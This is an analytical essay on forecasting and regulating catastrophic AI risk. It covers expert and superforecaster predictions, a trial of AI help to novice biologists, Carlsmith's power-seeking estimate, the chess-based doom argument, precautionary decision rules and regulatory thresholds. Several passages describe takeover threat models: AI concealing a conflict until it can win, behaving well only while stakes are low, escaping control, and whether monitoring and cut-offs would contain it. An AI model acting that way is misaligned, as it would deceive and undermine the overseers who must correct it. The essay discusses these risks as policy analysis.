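According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who rated the risk from AI as high tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear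 war, so part of the disagreement may come from differing general views of how fragile civilisation is.

The forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. Nobody can yet score those for 2100, but the tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, and by 2025 the institute had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

### Progress is easier to check than harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

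| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate,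 but still did not beat extending the trend.

One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The institute has also announced plans for a panel of experts whose predictions of AI progress it would track over time.

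Forecasts of harm have been tested much less. The 38 questions included some about biological and nuclear weapons, but many of these concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gave all of those events a probability near zero would have scored well without any insight into the real dangers. The institute also found no significant relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risk. A regulator therefore can't settle the dispute between the experts and the superforecasters by comparing their accuracy so far. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

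### Forecasts of biological uplift

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. That condition was plausible, since METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on such questions in their own specialties.

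It could take a long time to learn from experience which of the two risk figures is more accurate. At 0.3% a year, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is about 86%, and at 1.5% it is 47%. But researchers can test much sooner whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, which is one link in the argument.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a test with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their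 safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions) switched off.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results before they came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The forecasters clearly expected too many successes with AI, since a result as low as four in 77 would have been almost impossible if the true rate had been 27%.

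Together, the tournament and the trial suggest that forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate how much it helps people. Raising the trial forecasts to correct for the underestimates on benchmarks would have made them less accurate.

### What the trial leaves undecided

So few people completed the tasks that the comparison between the groups is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, this corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The median forecaster expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval. The trial therefore refutes the forecast of how many people would succeed with AI, but not the forecast that AI would more than double the success rate.

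Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, because the planned one had been so uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

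The AI models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and METR notes that it provides little direct evidence about teams of experts.

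Tests on a computer gave a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, against about 5% for those without, after adjustment for differences among people and questions. The two results are compatible, because an AI model may help a novice choose the right answer without helping her notice that her cells are dying. In a pathway model, though, the number for a laboratory step should come from laboratory experiments.

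When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters about the trial, most changed their estimate of the danger little or not at all. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. The trial improved the evidence about one step, but the forecasters still had to judge how that step affects the chance of an outbreak.

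### Multiplying six judgements

Hardly any step toward a catastrophe caused by AI itself has been tested even this much. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of such a catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. He divided the route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

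| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that seem good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
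| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith arrived at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that estimates built this way tend to be too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver estimated Trump's chances at about 2%, which is the result of giving him an even chance at each stage. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky says one mistake is failing to update the later probabilities on success in the earlier stages. A candidate who survives the first three is evidently stronger than he looked, so his chances at each later stage should be well above even. Yudkowsky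 adds that people hesitate to give any stage a probability of 95% or more, and that they overlook ways to reach the end without passing through every stage.

Slightly cautious estimates at each step can make the total much lower. If Carlsmith had put each of his first five steps ten percentage points higher, his total would have been 12%. But putting them ten points lower would have given 2%, so the arithmetic alone does not show whether his estimates were too low or too high.

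Defenders of the method reply that people usually make the opposite mistake. They find a detailed story convincing and forget that every detail has to come true. Dividing the story into steps corrects for this, and it lets a critic who thinks 5% is too low say which step should have a higher probability. A forecaster can also check the estimate by listing the things that must all go right for humanity to be safe. Four such things, each given a cautious 80%, imply a 59% chance of disaster. If the same person gets 5% from the steps to disaster and 59% from the conditions for safety, at least one set of guesses is wrong.

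Splitting a forecast into steps can show where forecasters disagree, but it does not settle the disagreement. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who estimated the same six steps reached overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

### Whether such estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a government limiting people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and they argue that an expert's private hunch does not meet that standard. A defender of the estimates can answer that a government also owes reasons to people exposed to a danger, including when it decides to do nothing. Nuclear regulators also use probabilities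 supplied by experts, although those experts can usually draw on records of similar equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that forecasters have no good basis for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them and calculating their orbits. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events to count, which is the reference class problem in its hardest form, and no theory from which to calculate the risk. Dividing the pathway into steps only partly answers this objection. Economists have some knowledge of one step, the incentives to build profitable machines, but there is no past case of a later step, humanity losing power to such a machine.

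The forecasts therefore rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure its quality for unique or very rare events. The Brier score's weakness at low probabilities supports their argument, as does the institute's failure to find a link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

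The wording of the question can affect a forecast more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated the risk at about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the institute had not tested them for it.

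Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear a danger are more likely to study it. Consistent with this, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of risk, underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did. Evidence that a group had a reason to be biased does not show how far its estimate is from the truth.

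Finally, they argue that unreliable probabilities lead to errors in policy, because even a tiny probability of human extinction can seem to justify almost any measure. They would rather have governments adopt measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This is a strong argument against choosing a policy because the risk is estimated at 5% rather than 1%. It is a weaker argument against using the estimates at all, because some decisions are the same across the whole range. Suppose a safeguard is justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and a long ban on new models only if it is above 10%. The safeguard is justified under both the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's estimate of 20%, so a government that trusts the range does not need to choose between them. It would have to choose when deciding on the ban, and no forecaster's record shows which group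 to believe. A government that thinks the true figure could be well below 0.12% would need another reason to adopt even the safeguard.

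## Reasons to act when no pathway can be named

A government that trusts neither its list of pathways nor the experts' probabilities may still have a reason to restrict a technology. It may believe that harm will occur even though it can't describe how. Or it may admit that it can't predict harm and still think it right to act. People who argue about AI often treat these positions as the same, but a flaw in the first doesn't weaken the second.

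### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the first position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about AI systems much more capable than people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of such systems. He had already written in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's Day joke, that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

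Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity facing a far more capable AI to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The person can be almost certain of losing but can't foresee Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should likewise expect to lose to such an AI, even if nobody can say how.

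Chess players can calculate that certainty using the Elo rating system. A player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports having a rating of about 1,100, against 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish. The 2,449-point difference gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million.

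That figure can be calculated without listing any moves, but it depends on ratings, which come from the results of earlier games. There are no such results for conflicts between humanity and a more capable AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares need reasons to think that such a conflict would resemble the game. The AI would have to have aims that conflict with people's, a large advantage in ability, and enough opportunity to use that advantage.

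### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, set out the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Members of both camps later set out their positions side by side in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

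The claim that AI and people will come into conflict needs an argument, whereas the rules of chess guarantee that the players want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them in detail, so they can't choose a system's aims precisely, and that almost any aim is easier to achieve with resources that people also need. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They argue that organisations give important work only to systems that have done well at less important work, so dangerous aims should show up early.

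This screening fails if a system behaves well only while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading AI models, but they consider it an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings. How serious the problem is depends on how well developers can interpret what they find. Parties with conflicting aims also don't have to fight until one side wins. Unlike chess players, who can't divide the board, they can often trade or leave each other alone.

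Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people gain power by using tools, including AI, so an AI system would face people with AI systems of their own. They think chess is a misleading guide to AI's advantage because it exposes human limits, notably speed, that matter little in most work. In many other tasks, chance causes most of the errors, and trained people may already do about as well as possible. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

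The AI Futures Project sees no reason why forecasting ability should be limited to the human level. Since 1980, when professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, researchers have found superforecasters and better ways of combining forecasts. The group concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields. Even in chess, speed may not explain why computers beat humans. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, could probably beat all the world's grandmasters working together with a day for each move, though nobody has tested this.

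### Playing without a queen

The need for room to act is easier to test in chess, because a strong player can start with fewer pieces. titotal played against Stockfish 14 with the engine under several such handicaps.

| Pieces Stockfish played without | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Queen | 90% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| One rook | 2% |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided obvious mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever possible, until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. With an extra rook, titotal played about 50 games before winning one. The results come from one amateur and few games, but they show that a large enough material advantage can outweigh a huge advantage in skill. The rating formula gave titotal almost no chance because it assumes both sides start with equal material.

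titotal acknowledges that the experiment can't show how large a handicap people would need against an AI. Hidden information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that people discovered early would still depend on them for electricity and computers. Readers objected that a capable AI would conceal the conflict until it could win, so discovering it early would itself be a contest of wits. An AI with access to money and computers could also add to its resources, which a chess player can hardly do. On the other hand, a commenter on the *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* thread argues that intelligence brings less reliable success in an uncertain world, just as a brilliant person could hardly predict next year's weather better than an ordinary one.

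Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, so they rely mainly on limiting how freely AI systems can act. Operators can audit and monitor systems, give them access only to what their tasks require, and install automatic cut-offs. The AI Futures Project agrees that these controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would contain a far more capable system. It compares the problem to running a spy agency, which needs good computer security but must also know that its staff aren't working for the enemy.

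The two camps also disagree about how much freedom to act people will give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, many of them in high-stakes decisions such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Both findings can be true, because an AI that gives advice a doctor can ignore has much less freedom to act than one that controls a power grid.

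### What would count against a prediction without a route

A year without disaster is little evidence against a prediction of disaster that names neither a route nor a date. The prediction about AI concerns systems far more capable than people, so safe experience with weaker ones is only indirect evidence. Dated predictions can fail, and Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who has repeatedly predicted doom may still be right.

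People can test the premises before anyone builds such a system. If researchers learned to detect unwanted aims reliably, and found none that persisted as systems grew more capable, a conflict would become less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion test whether AI would have an advantage over people, and they would have to reconsider if AI systems clearly beat trained people at either. They discount experiments in which people are persuaded only to change an opinion or give a small sum to charity, because neither shows that someone would do something dangerous. To test whether AI systems would have room to act, they propose tracking how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks. None of these tests settles the whole question, but if someone would accept no result as evidence against the premises, others cannot check their prediction.

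Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong aims a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. It also cites early 2020, when some people thought that worrying about a Covid-19 pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. It objects that very uncertain people sometimes act as if they were certain of safety. One can agree with this objection without believing that the AI would win.

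### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls for "cost-effective measures". A strong form requires precautions once an activity threatens harm, and makes the people behind the activity prove it safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to this. The principle appears in a growing body of European law, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*

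Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about harm doesn't justify inaction, but this leaves open what a government should do. The strong form requires proof that a technology is safe before it is allowed. Nobody can prove that for a technology with no record, so the strong form comes close to a ban on anything sufficiently new.

A more exact rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a new AI model. The figures are invented net benefits in billions of dollars.

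| Option | AI model is harmless | AI model has an unlisted danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | +10 | −1,000 |
| Release in stages | +8 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The worst outcomes are −1,000, −5 and 0, so the best choice under maximin is never to release the model. This would hold even if a harmless model were worth $8 trillion, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes.

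For this reason, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapting John Rawls's conditions for when maximin is reasonable. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. In the example, a loss of $1,000 billion may be unacceptable, but a loss of $5 billion probably is not. His conditions therefore support rejecting immediate release, but they don't support giving up the benefits of release in stages.

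Realism is the hardest requirement to meet when nobody can name a pathway. The chess argument may help even people who don't accept its conclusion. A catastrophe can be realistic even if the argument's premises are unproven, but someone has to show that they are credible for the AI system in question.

### When precaution forbids every option

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both. He argues that people fail to notice this because they focus on some risks and overlook others.

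The table is one-sided because it assumes that never releasing the AI model can't do harm. Suppose that criminals may soon obtain a similar model elsewhere, and that hospitals could use this one to repair flaws in their software first. If criminals do obtain one, immediate release is worth +10, release in stages +4, and never releasing −40. The worst outcome of never releasing is now −40, while that of release in stages is still −5, so maximin recommends release in stages. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it requires a list of outcomes, and omitting one can reverse which option it recommends.

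The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule must not also forbid the precaution it recommends when people judge the precaution's own dangers by the same standard of evidence. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets this test.

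If a merely conceivable catastrophe were enough to forbid releasing an AI model, it would also be enough to forbid withholding it, since the model might have helped to stop a pandemic. Steel would adjust the rule, perhaps by requiring a mechanism that scientists find credible. Only one of the two dangers may then meet the test. With software flaws, both do, because releasing the model helps attackers and withholding it hurts defenders. Applying the rule consistently may then rule out both immediate release and a ban, leaving a milder option such as release in stages.

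### How often precautions prove unnecessary

Critics of precaution say it produces many false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that writers had presented as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

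Only four of the 88 cases were confirmed as false alarms. These were American responses to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, no regulator had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the dispute concerned a trade-off between two risks.

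The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one died. Officials believed that every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The head of the disease-control agency and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break in a meeting because they thought distribution would take too long.

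Hansen and Tickner searched for cases that somebody had already called false alarms, and a few works supplied most of the 88 they found. The claim held up in four, or less than 5%. This figure does not measure how often precautions prove unnecessary, which would require a sample of all precautionary rules. The true number of false alarms among the 88 could also be higher, because the unsettled cases may include some. A ban may keep a false alarm from coming to light if researchers lose interest in a product that nobody can sell.

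Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. But the European Environment Agency chose those warnings for its reports because they had been ignored, so the comparison is between two selected lists. Two of the four false alarms also concerned natural diseases rather than technologies. The review is good evidence that critics exaggerate, but weak evidence about how often governments would be wrong to restrict a new technology.

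### Choosing what works in many futures

Robust decision-making requires less of forecasters than maximin or expected harm. Researchers at RAND developed it for problems on which experts can't agree on one model or set of probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes describe it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts calculate the results of a proposed policy in many possible futures. They look for common features among the futures in which it fails, change the policy to cope with them, and repeat the process. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

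They often measure failure by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result any available policy could have achieved in the same future. In the example with all three possibilities, the largest regret is $1,000 billion for immediate release, $50 billion for never releasing and $6 billion for release in stages. With only the two columns in the table, release in stages also has the best expected result if the chance of an unlisted danger is between about 0.2% and 62%.

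A set of futures can be as incomplete as a list of pathways, so the method works best with measures that don't depend on the details of the danger, such as the ability to withdraw a product quickly.

In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, applied similar reasoning to AI systems that do AI research. Employees of AI companies had called on governments to "pace" AI development. Fist and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its costs, so they looked for preparations that would be worth making either way. Each had to meet five criteria:

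- It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It does not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It avoids creating a regulator whose powers others could easily misuse.

The first recommendation is for companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research. The second is for Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and transparency about risk management. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reports, whistleblower protection and transparency, although they expect a very different future.

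Whether a policy is low-regret depends on which futures a person takes seriously. Fist and colleagues include extending America's lead over China among their low-regret policies, to gain time and bargaining power. Someone who thinks a race between countries is the main danger could regret that a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the same problem in their own proposals. If AI is a normal technology, releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders, but if AI could escape control, open release makes it harder to contain. Restricting access has the opposite effects. A government considering such measures has to decide which future it fears more.

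Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They want a stronger justification for a restriction the more it acts before harm has appeared, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. As a warning, they note that the American government once restricted encryption software for fear of criminals, and that encryption later made online banking possible. They would rather governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals and schools find their own software flaws. They estimate that restricting access to AI models delays dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. That delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions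 might help in the short run.

### Collingridge's dilemma

More research reduces uncertainty about a technology's harms, but the technology may become entrenched while the research is under way. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can change a technology easily while it is young, but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, workers and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

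Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse and technologies that remain easy to correct, rather than early bans. Staged release fits this advice, because a company can withdraw an AI model from a few hundred users more easily than from hospitals that have rebuilt their work around it. It fits less well when the first step is irreversible, such as letting anyone download a model. A precaution against such a step has to take effect beforehand, so a government needs a trigger that it can observe before any harm occurs.

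## What a threshold is and what it assumes

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value faces more regulatory scrutiny. The US Federal Reserve, for example, applies closer scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping. Most risks rise gradually, so any fixed line will separate some cases with nearly the same risk, such as a bank with $249 billion in assets and one with $251 billion.

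### Five quantities a rule can use

The quantity determines how early officials can apply the rule and how much they have to assume about its connection with harm.

| Threshold on | What people measure | When they can know it | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and size of harm | Once someone has made an estimate | The estimate includes the pathways that matter |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | During or after training | Tests reveal the ability, and more ability means more harm |
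| Compute | Arithmetic used in training | Before training, from the developer's plans | More arithmetic brings more ability, and more ability more harm |
| Company size | Staff, revenue or spending | At any time | The most dangerous models come from large companies |
| Rate of progress | Change in ability over a period | After at least two measurements | Faster change leaves too little time to prepare |

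Risk thresholds are common in older industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The other thresholds in the table use proxies, which stand in for risk because risk is hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as a rough guide to a model's ability, and ability as a better but still imperfect guide to risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but its link to harm is the least direct.

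Company size suits rules meant to spare small firms. Bommasani and colleagues think it suits AI safety less well, because a small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek did in China, and a large company in another industry may come under the rule just for experimenting with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still argues for regulating companies instead of models, because developers keep changing what a model is. Around 2024 they learned to improve a finished model's reasoning through extensive further training. Thresholds written earlier would have missed some of the resulting models, even though these were among the most capable. A rule that applied to the companies would have covered them.

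A threshold on the rate of progress might require a company to notify the government if the length of task its models can complete doubles in under four months. Such a rule would miss a dangerous ability that developed slowly. Other proposals measure how far a model is from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one, with officials resetting the threshold every three months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for AI models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best. These thresholds keep up with the technology, but a model can fall below them when other models improve, even if its own abilities have not changed.

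### A trigger or a ban

Crossing a threshold may require only a closer look, or it may require the activity to stop. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds. They consider a plant unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

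AI companies have also set warning thresholds below their main ones. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an "early warning" threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues want companies' plans for the highest level to include refusing to release a model. They also want governments, academics and civil society to help set that level, by analogy with food and medicines, whose makers do not decide alone what is safe enough.

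A regulator needs much stronger evidence to ban a model than to have it tested. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, testing takes some of the developer's time and money, but a ban deprives the developer of the product and the public of its benefits.

### Four premises

The argument for using thresholds instead of forecasts has four premises, and the thresholds that best satisfy them are the most weakly connected to harm.

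The first premise is that officials can measure the quantity before harm occurs. Compute meets this condition easily, since developers estimate it for their own budgets before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds because they let governments examine a model early instead of reacting to problems once people are using it. A threshold on the number of users, such as the 45 million a month at which the European Union imposes extra duties on online platforms, takes effect only after release. Timing also limits which duties are possible. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly follow rules about training data if it learns after release that they applied.

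Thresholds are also supposed to treat everyone alike. Two companies with the same figure have the same duties, whatever officials think of their managers. But this requires an agreed way to measure the figure, and preferably someone outside the company who can check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an AI policy in New York to warn that if companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may do nothing.

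The third premise is that a threshold is harder to argue away than a forecast. A company that has already paid to develop a model has an incentive to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the limit in advance prevents this. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, says that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

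Once a limit is fixed, companies have a reason to skew the measurements compared against it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold encourages companies to produce low estimates. One remedy they propose is to have a different assessor judge each step in a pathway, such as acquiring a biological weapon or releasing it. A company can appear to stay below a capability threshold by testing its model half-heartedly. Compute is harder to understate, although developers can still dispute how to count the compute used by another model to generate some of the training data.

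Finally, a threshold may cover pathways that nobody has listed. A rule based on compute or general ability applies whatever the eventual harm, but it helps only if the unlisted dangers also grow with the measured quantity and the duties it imposes work against them. Protecting a model from theft makes many kinds of misuse harder, while a filter for questions about pathogens guards against one. A threshold on a narrow ability, such as answering virology questions, covers little beyond the pathway its designers had in mind, and a risk threshold covers only what the estimate includes. Regulators who want protection against unlisted pathways therefore have to accept a proxy that is less directly tied to harm.

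### Whether the line needs a pathway

A regulator who adopts the earlier rule for models that solve more than 60% of a benchmark of software flaws has to explain why she chose 60% and not 40%. Any explanation seems to require a view of what criminals could do at each level. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace the model's result. On this view, the regulator is still relying on a pathway model, but critics cannot inspect it because nobody has written it down.

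Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first set an explicit limit on expected harm, say $36 million a year for ransom attacks on hospitals, and then use a pathway model to find the capability threshold that matches that limit. An AI model above the threshold could still go ahead if safeguards kept the expected harm below the limit.

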